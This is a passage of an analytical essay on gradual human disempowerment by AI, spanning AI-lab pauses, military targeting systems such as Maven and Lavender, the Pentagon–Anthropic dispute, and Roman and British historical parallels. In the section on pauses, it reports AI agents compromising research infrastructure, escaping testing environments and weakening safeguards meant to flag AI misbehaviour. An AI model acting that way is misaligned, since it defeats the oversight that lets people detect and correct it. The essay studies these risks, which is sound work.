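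The AI raters agreed with human raters to within one level more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The large differences between subjects are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

One experiment bears on step 4 of the argument, that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do. Developers train assistants partly with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used a standard preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither worsened the problem nor reduced it. Users rated disempowering conversations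 higher than average, so training on raw ratings might well have made the problem worse.

The researchers could not track users across conversations or find out whether employers still needed them. Their measure may even move in the wrong direction, since programming has the lowest rates of situational disempowerment but is also the work that people have handed over most completely. A programmer who delegates a whole job to Claude, understands what it did and approves of the result counts as fully empowered under this definition, even if the firm is about to decide it no longer needs a programmer. The researchers accept that institutions could stop needing people whether or not individuals were being misled.

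### Pauses, delays and the pressure to go on

AI companies paused or delayed their own projects several times in 2026. If they had been unable to, the argument that AI is gradually disempowering humans would rest on much more than forecasts. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

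This is the behaviour Davidson expects of leaders who want to stay in control. They saw or expected a problem and gave up something valuable to deal with it, though not much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

OpenAI's records show why a pause may achieve less than it seems to. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra models because early evidence suggested they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the tracked training work fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI notes that computing power "remains valuable and flexible". People effectively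 controlled one family of models, but the overall pace of training barely changed.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would prefer a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That same weekend, OpenAI published its account of how fast it was automating research. Anthropic would like a way to pause frontier development worldwide that countries and companies could verify, but it argues that if one lab paused alone, this would only change who leads. Companies that want to continue have an obvious interest in making this argument, but their behaviour is consistent with it. Each has accepted delays of weeks, and none has stopped competing.

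A few executives made every one of these decisions to stop, which fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better than a future in which nobody is in control. Outsiders can also go to court. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. If the court agrees and OpenAI complies, explicit control will have worked in the ordinary way. A harder case is OpenAI's disclosure in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. OpenAI found the problem, but the episode shows that delegating routine engineering to AI can also mean delegating part of the work of checking AI.

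### Which steps of the argument the figures test

Step 3 of the argument claims that institutions come to need people less and that people then lose control of them. The 2026 figures are almost entirely about the first claim. AI now does a good deal of research work that only people could do at the start of the year, but the AI companies still need staff. OpenAI's work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, which the company attributed partly to new hires. In the economy as a whole, the most suggestive sign that institutions need people less is the white-collar jobs gap, which could also have other causes.

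Nobody has yet measured the second half. The AI companies would be a good place to start, because their researchers have had unusual influence over their employers as a result of being hard to replace. If AI takes over most of what those researchers do, it should become clear whether staff who object to a release can still influence the decision by threatening to resign. The figures also don't cover step 5, the spread of lost control from one institution to another. Measuring that would require following the same change through, for example, a labour market and then an election.

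Authority would be easier to measure than influence. A benefits office like Nevada's could publish how often its referees reverse the AI. A rate near zero could mean either that the AI was nearly always right or that the referees had stopped reading its recommendations. To find out which, the office could give referees a few recommendations with known errors and count how many they approved.

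## How much military work has been handed to AI

Armed forces could run the same test on the officers who approve targets, whose mistakes can kill people. But neither the United States nor Israel has published how often its officers reject a target that AI suggests. Most of what outsiders know about military AI comes from official statements, leaks, exercises and, since this year's dispute over Claude, court opinions.

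### What AI does and who decides

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video. Palantir, a data company, now builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains how a strike works. Maven puts video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and US Central Command was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software labels a possible target, and an analyst checks the label. Maven then compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target. An officer picks one, orders the attack on the same screen and watches the result.

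Palantir added Claude, a language model, to this process in late 2024. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could then sort targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Some drones in Ukraine carry software that can steer them the last stretch to a target the pilot has already chosen, because jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot.

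| Work | What AI does | Who makes the final decision | Time for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Labels objects and finds patterns | An analyst confirms the label | No official figure |
| Target selection | Lists and ranks targets | An officer approves each one | About 20 seconds in one Israeli account; no official figure |
| Strike planning | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a route | A commander chooses | No official figure |
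| Logistics and paperwork | Compares fuel and munitions, drafts documents | The responsible officer or official | Ordinary office deadlines |
| Drone guidance | Steers towards a chosen target | The pilot, beforehand | None after the link fails |

Office work has changed less than targeting. One US official told the trade publication DefenseScoop that he needed four hours on government systems for work he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude, because the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal did not let him build agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

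### Maven in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House says it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and that all of them were legitimate. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said AI helped his officers decide faster than the enemy could react. The military also says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

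Outsiders have found these claims hard to check. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called the extent of its use unclear. News organisations did document the destruction of civilian buildings. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed maps that still showed the school as part of a military base, and said the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and pointed to human error. Both explanations could be right, since even an officer who reviewed the strike carefully might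 have approved it if the review relied on the same outdated map.

The campaign's pace is weaker evidence of hasty review than it looks. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Twenty people working eight hours a day on nothing else could have spent 28 minutes on each target. On the first day, when there were more than 1,000 targets, they would have had less than ten minutes for each, though staff had probably prepared many of those targets beforehand.

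The time spent checking each target therefore depends on how many people do the checking, and part of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. A retired colonel who led Maven's development at that corps claimed a smaller reduction for planning a whole operation on the scale of the Iraq War, which he said took a tenth of the staff (Hvylya, relaying The Economist). Both claims concern exercises or planning, and the colonel has a stake in the system's reputation.

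Having fewer reviewers matters more because the software has been less accurate than human analysts in tests. In US military tests reported as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and analysts about 84%, according to Tech Brew. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, but the Pentagon has released no comparable accuracy figure for Iran.

### Lavender in Gaza

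The clearest account of brief human review comes from Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Lavender, a system that looked for links between individuals and militant groups, at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. An Israeli intelligence source told The Guardian that he spent about 20 seconds on each and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*). At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five 40-hour weeks.

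The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. One anonymous reviewer said he examined each target for 20 seconds, which doesn't contradict that rule, though his experience may not be typical.

A former Israeli military chief of staff said another AI system could produce about 100 targets a day, where officers had previously found about 50 a year. At that rate, giving each target the same scrutiny as before would have required roughly 700 times as many reviewers.

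### Dependence on speed and on suppliers

An army comes to depend on fast machines when it would lose the fight by stopping to check their decisions. Navies reached this point decades ago with guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no crew could react in time. Those guns have a narrow job, in which almost anything approaching fast enough is a threat. Choosing targets in a city requires far more judgement, but there is pressure to do it quickly too, since a mobile missile launcher may move before a strike is approved. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that people will stop double-checking the system, which would make their approval a formality.

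Judging by the Iran figures, the United States could still review most targets more slowly if it employed more people to do it. Replacing the companies that supply and update its AI would be harder. Palantir runs the Maven platform, and for more than a year Claude was the only language model it used. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, where adding another supplier took months of security work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "We were single-threaded on one vendor" after the Pentagon had decided, in the middle of a war, to stop using Anthropic.

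### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons (Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here* (2026)). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The Pentagon pressed four leading AI companies to accept such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

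Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the next dates from the court record. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which also barred contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. On 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. OpenAI had announced a deal for the same classified networks within hours of Hegseth's first public announcement against Anthropic. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after protests.

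The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Amodei replied that the two limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. In practice, the distinction was less clear. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation already under way. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations".

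However, "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is vague or older than the technology. The Oman Observer column says the talks collapsed over bulk commercial data, which the government can buy legally and which AI could assemble into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The column also concedes that elected officials answer to the public in a way that company executives do not. I find both points persuasive, and together they make a good case for Congress to set the limits, which it had not done.

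Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocked the measures challenged in that case but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the supply chain risk designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not to punish it for supporting AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive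 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree to.

Meanwhile the Pentagon replaced Claude. In March its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the switch in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Michael said that by 10 September Maven had switched "months ago" and about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). That was about a month after the 180 days ran out. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

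Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but Palantir is a contractor with business to protect. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several competing suppliers now gives the Pentagon a stronger bargaining position with each, but it still needs at least one of them, as well as Palantir.

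### Rules on human control

US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. Policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed that people should control that decision, but set up no inspections. China has supported banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, such as those that nobody can stop after launch.

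Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three against.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, gives rivals a selfish reason to want such a rule. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack, but he distrusted the system and correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Petrov's disobedience benefited Americans at least as much as Russians.

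An example with invented numbers shows why this holds for both sides. Suppose a country's warning system would start an accidental war once in 1,000 years if officers check it, and once in 100 years if they don't. Both countries then face a yearly risk of about 1 in 500 if both keep their officers, 1 in 91 if one removes them, and 1 in 50 if both do. Each country is safer if the other keeps its officers, whatever it does with its own. A country may still remove its own if it thinks speed would win a war, so an agreement to keep officers would need some way to catch cheating.

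Fujimoto and Benz say that no test exists for AI comparable to the one nuclear inspectors used to tell two Soviet missiles apart. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. A drone that waits for a pilot's permission may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left.

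Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI, along with tamper-resistant safeguards. Monitoring might reveal a large military training project, but it would probably miss drone guidance, which can run on a cheap chip. A government could use secure logs to prove that someone had pressed a button before each strike. The logs could also record how long the person took, which would expose a 20-second review. But the government would have to let its rival see records of its own attacks. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that states have failed for decades to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, and that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

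A rule covering only nuclear launches seems the most practical to me. There are few launch sites, the crews are known, and inspectors could check that a launch physically requires two people. But that check would not show whether the crew's information came from an AI system the crew could not question.

### Whether soldiers can still refuse

Soldiers in both wars could still refuse orders. Pilots still flew, crews loaded bombs, and according to official accounts an officer approved each target. In some places, though, AI has reduced the chance that the person approving a strike knows enough to object. Lavender's reviewer could have rejected any name on the list, but he had little basis for doing so after a 20-second review.

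Another loss comes from cutting staff. Suppose an air campaign needs 2,000 targeting staff and 20,000 others to fly, load and repair the aircraft. If AI reduces the targeting staff to 20, as in the American exercises, the campaign still needs 91% of the original people, and a mass refusal would still stop it. But it has lost 99% of its targeting staff, the people who might have noticed that a target was a school. These totals are invented, and no one has published the real ones for Iran or Gaza, so the evidence suggests the direction of the change but gives little indication of its size.

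Software now blocks some tasks that a soldier would once have had to refuse. When Claude's restrictions stopped it from doing a task, a company had written those restrictions and no soldier had objected. The government removed that supplier within about seven months, so built-in limits that the government dislikes are a doubtful substitute for a soldier's conscience.

Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about losing troops who might refuse to fire on their own citizens. The campaigns in Iran and Gaza didn't test whether troops would refuse, because both were against people abroad or under occupation. Neither the United States nor Israel has an automated force that could hold a city's streets, and a government that wanted to clear a crowd would still have to ask people to do it.

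## Whether power can pass without a decisive conflict

Governments still need people to disperse crowds, so anyone who wants to take power from a population has to consider who would win a fight. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a fight, even if no AI system plots to take it. Rome looks like a precedent, since the last emperor to rule in Italy left the throne alive and with a pension, but "without a decisive conflict" can mean several things.

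To say that power passed "without a decisive conflict" may mean that nobody fought or threatened to fight. It may mean that people fought a great deal, but no single result settled who ruled. Or it may mean that the people who lost power took no part in the fight that took it from them, as when two large investors fight for control of a company and the small shareholders find that their votes no longer count.

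One way to judge whether a battle or coup was decisive is to imagine that the losing side had won. The fight probably was decisive if that side would then have kept power, but if it would soon have lost power anyway, the cause lies elsewhere. The answers are guesswork, but asking the question makes it harder to assume that the best-known date was the turning point.

### Three generals who ruled through emperors

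Stilicho, Aetius and Ricimer dominated the western government for about 50 of the 77 years from 395 to 472. As supreme general, each led the field army at court and had authority over the regional and frontier commanders. Many of those commanders had to take their chief clerk from the staffs of the generals at court, which made it hard to keep secrets from the supreme general. However, civilian officials still collected the taxes, and only an emperor could make laws or appoint those officials. A general who wanted to govern therefore needed an emperor who would approve whatever laws and appointments he wanted.

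Stilicho had married Theodosius's niece and claimed that the dying emperor had asked him to look after both his sons. The eastern court refused to let him near Arcadius, but in the West he acted as guardian to Honorius, who married two of Stilicho's daughters in turn. When Arcadius died in 408, Stilicho planned to go to Constantinople to settle the succession. Olympius, a palace official, spread the story that Stilicho wanted the eastern throne for his own son. Troops at Pavia mutinied and killed several of the government's most senior men.

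Stilicho had barbarian soldiers willing to fight for him, but he did not lead them against the mutineers. He went to Ravenna and took refuge in a church. Soldiers swore that they had orders only to arrest him, but when he came out they produced a second order, for his death. He told his attendants not to resist. Honorius had removed the most powerful man in the West without a battle, but afterwards a series of ministers governed for him, followed by another general, Constantius. Meanwhile, Roman troops in the Italian cities murdered the families of barbarian soldiers, which drove many of those soldiers to join Alaric.

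Aetius held the supreme command for 21 years under Valentinian III, who had become emperor at six. He used Huns to fight Goths and Burgundians, and in 451 he used Goths to fight Attila's Huns. Attila died in 453, and Valentinian may have concluded that he no longer needed Aetius. In September 454, while Aetius was going through the tax accounts with him in the palace, Valentinian leapt up and killed him with the help of a chamberlain. Someone is supposed to have told the emperor that he had cut off his right hand with his left. Six months later, two of Aetius's former followers killed Valentinian in front of his soldiers, who did nothing. Much of this detail comes from Greek historians whose works survive only in fragments. Gordon explains in *Age of Attila* that western writers of the time left little more than meagre chronicles.

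Ricimer reversed the pattern. He and Majorian, a fellow general, defeated the emperor Avitus in battle at Piacenza in 456 and deposed him. In 461 Ricimer executed Majorian, who was by then emperor, and afterwards governed through Libius Severus, who had little authority outside Italy. Severus died in 465, and for about 17 months Ricimer ran Italy with no western emperor. He then accepted Anthemius, a candidate from Constantinople, as emperor and married his daughter, but the two men fell out. In 472 Ricimer besieged his father-in-law in Rome for several months, took the city and had him killed. Ricimer died of an illness a few weeks later.

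Avitus lost his throne in a single battle, but no battle put Honorius or Valentinian under a general's control. Both became emperor as children, and any child emperor needed someone to govern for him. Unusually, the arrangement continued after they grew up. The generals did fight each other for the position, though. Bonifatius defeated Aetius in 432 but died of a wound soon afterwards. Had Bonifatius lived, Valentinian would still have been under a general's control, though probably a different general's.

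In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines that, at worst, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed ferociously above, and afterwards control whatever those systems had won. The emperor Honorius had a similar refuge in Ravenna, which Procopius describes in *History of the Wars, Books V and VI* (1919 translation) as ringed by rivers and marshes, with shoals that kept ships more than five kilometres from the shore. Honorius died there of natural causes in 423, still emperor, but he had never fully controlled the armies that fought in his name. Davidson assumes that the AI systems stay loyal, but an emperor had no way to inspect a general's aims. If people could check their AI systems' aims, they would be in a much better position than Honorius.

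### How Romulus lost his throne

Orestes came from Pannonia, around modern Hungary, and had once been Attila's secretary. According to an anonymous chronicle printed with Ammianus Marcellinus's *Res Gestae* (1935), he marched an army on Ravenna in 475, and the emperor Julius Nepos fled to Dalmatia by ship. Orestes gave the throne to his teenage son, Romulus, who was the last emperor in Italy. There was no battle, but Nepos fled because he expected to lose one.

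The army that had made Romulus emperor soon asked for a third of the land of Italy in return. According to Novo Scriptorium's *Ricimer, Odovacar & the last phantom Emperors in the Roman West* (2021), the barbarian troops had wives and children in the garrison towns but no permanent homes. They knew that Goths and Burgundians in Gaul had received a share of Roman estates, and they wanted similar terms. Orestes refused. The reference publisher EBSCO says he broke a promise of land, whereas Procopius mentions only the refusal.

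Heather describes the revolt as a dispute over pay and cites Procopius, who writes only of land. The accounts are compatible if the soldiers wanted land because they could no longer count on their wages. But they may instead have wanted what their counterparts in Gaul had, and would have asked for it even if the treasury had been full. In that case the revolt would be weaker evidence that lost taxes brought down the last emperor.

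Odoacer, an officer in the emperor's own guard, offered to meet the soldiers' demand if they made him their ruler. Accounts of the fighting differ. Procopius writes that the troops killed Orestes as soon as he refused. In the chronicle, Odoacer kills him at Piacenza, and then his brother Paulus in a pine wood outside Ravenna. In EBSCO's version, Orestes held out in Pavia until the city fell. World History Encyclopedia adds that he escaped and raised another force, and that what was left of the Roman army fought a last battle at Ravenna after the troops had declared Odoacer king. None of these sources is close to the events. Procopius was writing some 70 years later, and the chronicle says Romulus reigned for ten years, when he reigned for less than one. But in all of them, people were killed and the fighting ended quickly.

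Odoacer spared Romulus, reportedly because he was young and handsome. Romulus posed no danger, and Odoacer sent him to live with his relatives in Campania on a generous allowance of 6,000 *solidi* a year. At the rates Heather uses, that would have paid about 1,000 infantrymen.

### Why so little changed in Italy

Odoacer left the administration of Italy much as it was. He needed tax revenue, and the existing officials knew how to collect it. According to an article on museum-digital, an online museum catalogue, he had the support of the Senate, presented himself as a client of the eastern emperor Zeno, and often used the Roman title of patrician as well as king. Senators had little to gain by defending Romulus, whom Orestes had installed only the year before, and Italy had already managed without a resident emperor under Ricimer. A delegation from the Senate told Zeno that one emperor was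 now enough for both halves of the Empire.

Zeno replied that they should take Nepos back, but he addressed Odoacer as patrician. He could hardly have done more. Bury (1923), in *History of the Later Roman Empire*, relates that Zeno had fled Constantinople in January 475 and recovered it only in August 476, after a rival's general accepted a bribe and let Zeno's army pass. The next year his treasury could barely pay his soldiers. Bury takes fairly seriously Odoacer's polite claim to be serving Zeno, and his chapter title refers to a "German Viceroyalty in Italy".

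Zeno later found an easier way to remove Odoacer, which was to encourage Theoderic, a Gothic leader whose followers were troubling the Balkans, to take Italy for himself. Theoderic beat Odoacer in several battles and besieged him in Ravenna into a third year. The two then agreed to rule as equals, but Theoderic killed Odoacer at a feast. Many Romans served one side or the other, but the war was between two barbarian commanders, and the Romans of Italy had to accept whoever won.

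Romans lived fairly well under Theoderic. Procopius praises him for keeping the laws and protecting the country, and says he was a usurper in name but in fact "as truly an emperor" as any. Senators still held high office. But when informers accused two of the most eminent, Symmachus and his son-in-law Boethius, of plotting against him, Theoderic had both men killed without a proper inquiry and confiscated their property. They had kept their rank under the new ruler, but no institution could protect them from him. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

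Procopius also gives what may be the earliest account of Rome's fall as a gradual loss of control. As the barbarians in the army grew stronger, he writes, the standing of Roman soldiers declined, until the newcomers were tyrannising the Romans "under the fair name of alliance". His chronology is muddled, because he puts the alliance both shortly before 476 and before Alaric. He had served with the army that Justinian sent to take Italy from the Goths, so he had a motive to portray barbarian rule there as an abuse of Roman trust.

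### A quiet end to a violent century

The historian Arnaldo Momigliano called 476 "the noiseless fall of an empire". *Decline and Fall of Rome* (Early World History, 2012) quotes the phrase and adds that Adrianople had shocked people far more. In *Why Did Rome Fall?*, Niccolai imagines a traveller announcing the end of the Roman Empire in Constantinople that year and being ridiculed. Most people could not have noticed a turning point, because emperors had come and gone in Italy for 20 years and another general had declined to appoint one.

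The century before 476 was violent. Between 378 and 472 the Goths destroyed an eastern field army, two Roman armies fought each other at the Frigidus, the Goths and later the Vandals sacked Rome, and Ricimer besieged it. Odoacer met so little resistance in 476 because these wars had left the emperor in Italy with hardly any soldiers except the ones in revolt.

Heather puts the point of no return in the later 460s, which makes the failed expedition of 468 against the Vandals the best candidate for a decisive fight. But the expedition did not transfer power, because Geiseric already held Africa. He had taken Carthage by surprise in 439, during a peace. The defeat mattered because it ended the last good chance of recovery, and a government can lose such a chance without noticing.

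### The king's customs duties

When Davidson asked how the people who formally run a state could lose control of it, Kulveit pointed to the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Officials have collected customs in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has neither power. In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud similarly asked how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre".

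A reader of the exchange objected that British kings lost power through open conflict rather than a subtle process. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed. His son recovered the throne but accepted more restrictions. James II challenged Parliament again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who agreed to give up much of the royal power. Americans rebelled over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. The reader argued that Parliament asked peacefully for the rest only after these events, and that kings agreed because they feared execution. On this view, the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in a few countries followed by surrender in the others, which is much closer to the usual AI takeover story than to gradual disempowerment.

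Kulveit's own example supports the objection. Charles I and Parliament quarrelled over customs duties, among other things, in the years before the war. Parliament had customarily granted these duties to a new king for life, but in 1625 the House of Commons offered them to Charles for only one year, and he went on collecting them without its consent.

However, the objection has the later history in the wrong order. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and in 1760 George III exchanged most of his hereditary revenues for a fixed yearly sum from Parliament. Both dates come before the American and French revolutions. After 1689 kings needed Parliament to vote money for their wars, and ministers who could deliver those votes became hard to dismiss. In 1834 William IV replaced a government he disliked, but his new prime minister failed to win a majority at the election, and the old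 ministers were back within five months. Nobody had to threaten the king's life to defeat him, although fear of revolution had helped push him into accepting electoral reform two years earlier.

Another reader questioned whether kings had complete power to begin with. Medieval kings may have claimed it, but they depended on great landowners, who tolerated a king because he gave them a way to settle disputes without fighting, and who sometimes removed an unpopular one. If so, Duvenaud's description of a king who began with all the power exaggerates how much kings had to lose.

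The monarchy is good evidence for Kulveit's narrow point to Davidson that a title can survive for centuries after the power has gone. It is weaker evidence about how people might lose power to AI. Kings lost control to ministers and members of parliament whose money and votes they needed. That is closer to the dependence Hendrycks and colleagues describe than to a world in which institutions stop needing people.

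### Rulers who changed their minds

The reader who raised the executed kings also suggested that some kings and aristocrats gave up more power than they had to because they were sincerely persuaded by what they read, since most of the best writers were commoners. He thought this mattered less than the threat of revolution but was a closer parallel to AI, since people might read AI-written arguments for giving power to AI and come to agree. He hoped that in open debate such arguments would succeed only if they were right, as he believed the arguments for parliamentary government were.

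He named no ruler who gave up power for this reason alone, and such a ruler is hard to find. The king of Bhutan may come closest. He handed day-to-day government to ministers in 1998, had a constitution drafted that allowed parliament to remove a monarch, and abdicated in 2006, before the first parliamentary elections. Many of his subjects said they would rather he stayed. But he could also see that mass protests in nearby Nepal had forced the king there to give up his powers that same year.

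Persuasion is the only route in these examples that might involve no threat, and it is also the hardest to judge from outside. A person convinced by a good argument and a person manipulated by a clever AI may both say they decided freely, and there would be no battle in either case.

### Battles and threats

Some of these events look different if the losing side wins.

| Conflict | What might have followed if the losers had won |
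|---|---|
| Expedition to Africa, 468 | The West recovers its best revenue and perhaps rebuilds a regular army |
| Siege of Rome, 472 | Anthemius is free of Ricimer but controls little beyond Italy |
| Odoacer's revolt, 476 | Orestes governs through Romulus until the troops find another leader |
| English Civil War, 1642–1646 | Charles I rules with weak parliaments, or none |
| Invasion of England, 1688 | James II keeps his throne and much of his power |

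The English wars look decisive by this standard, and the coup of 476 does not, at least for the power of emperors. Odoacer's revolt took away the emperor's title after earlier wars and generals had taken most of his power. In the path Duvenaud considers most likely for AI, humans would also lose most of their power before they lost their formal authority.

Rome therefore supports the claim that people can lose power without a decisive battle, but not the stronger claim that they can lose it without violence or the threat of violence. Nepos fled by sea from an army, and James II in effect did the same when he fled to France in 1688 after little fighting in England. In both cases there was no battle because everyone was confident about who would win.

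The same could be true of gradual disempowerment. If people didn't revolt because they knew that automated police would defeat them, force would explain their obedience even though no conflict had occurred. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no threat is necessary in the earlier stages, when firms and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better. Neither the Roman nor the British case tests that part of the account, because in both cases the people who gained power wanted it and were prepared to fight for it.

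## Whether delegated functions can be taken back

The Eastern Empire also had generals willing to fight for power. It recruited barbarians on much the same terms as the West, and twice in the fifth century a commander of barbarian origin could dictate to the emperor in Constantinople. Both times the court got rid of him, and the eastern state survived. Its history helps show whether a government that has handed over its fighting to others can regain control, and what it loses in the process.

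### The fall of Gainas

Gainas was a Goth who had risen from the ranks, and Alaric had served under him in the campaign of 394. In 399 the eastern government sent Gainas against Tribigild, whose Gothic cavalry had revolted in Phrygia. Gainas reported that the rebels were too strong to beat and advised the emperor Arcadius to dismiss his chief minister, Eutropius, as they demanded. Arcadius dismissed him. Gainas then joined the rebels openly, made Arcadius hand over several leading politicians, and moved his troops into the capital.

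Gainas held Constantinople for a few months. In July 400 he decided to leave, and as his men were filing out they began fighting with the townspeople, who shut the gates and killed the Goths still inside. Zosimus puts the dead at about 7,000, a figure nobody can check. The dead probably included soldiers' families, and many died in a church where they had taken refuge.

Gainas still had an army and tried to take it across the Hellespont to Asia. The court sent Fravitta against him, another Gothic general, who had once killed a fellow Goth in a quarrel over whether to stay loyal to Rome. Fravitta's warships caught Gainas's men on improvised rafts and destroyed most of them. Gainas fled across the Danube, where Uldin's Huns killed him and sent his head to Constantinople.

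The court therefore defeated one barbarian commander with the help of two others. It changed its habits afterwards, and for a couple of decades civilian ministers ran the government without a dominant general. The court had Fravitta executed within about five years.

### Aspar and the Isaurians

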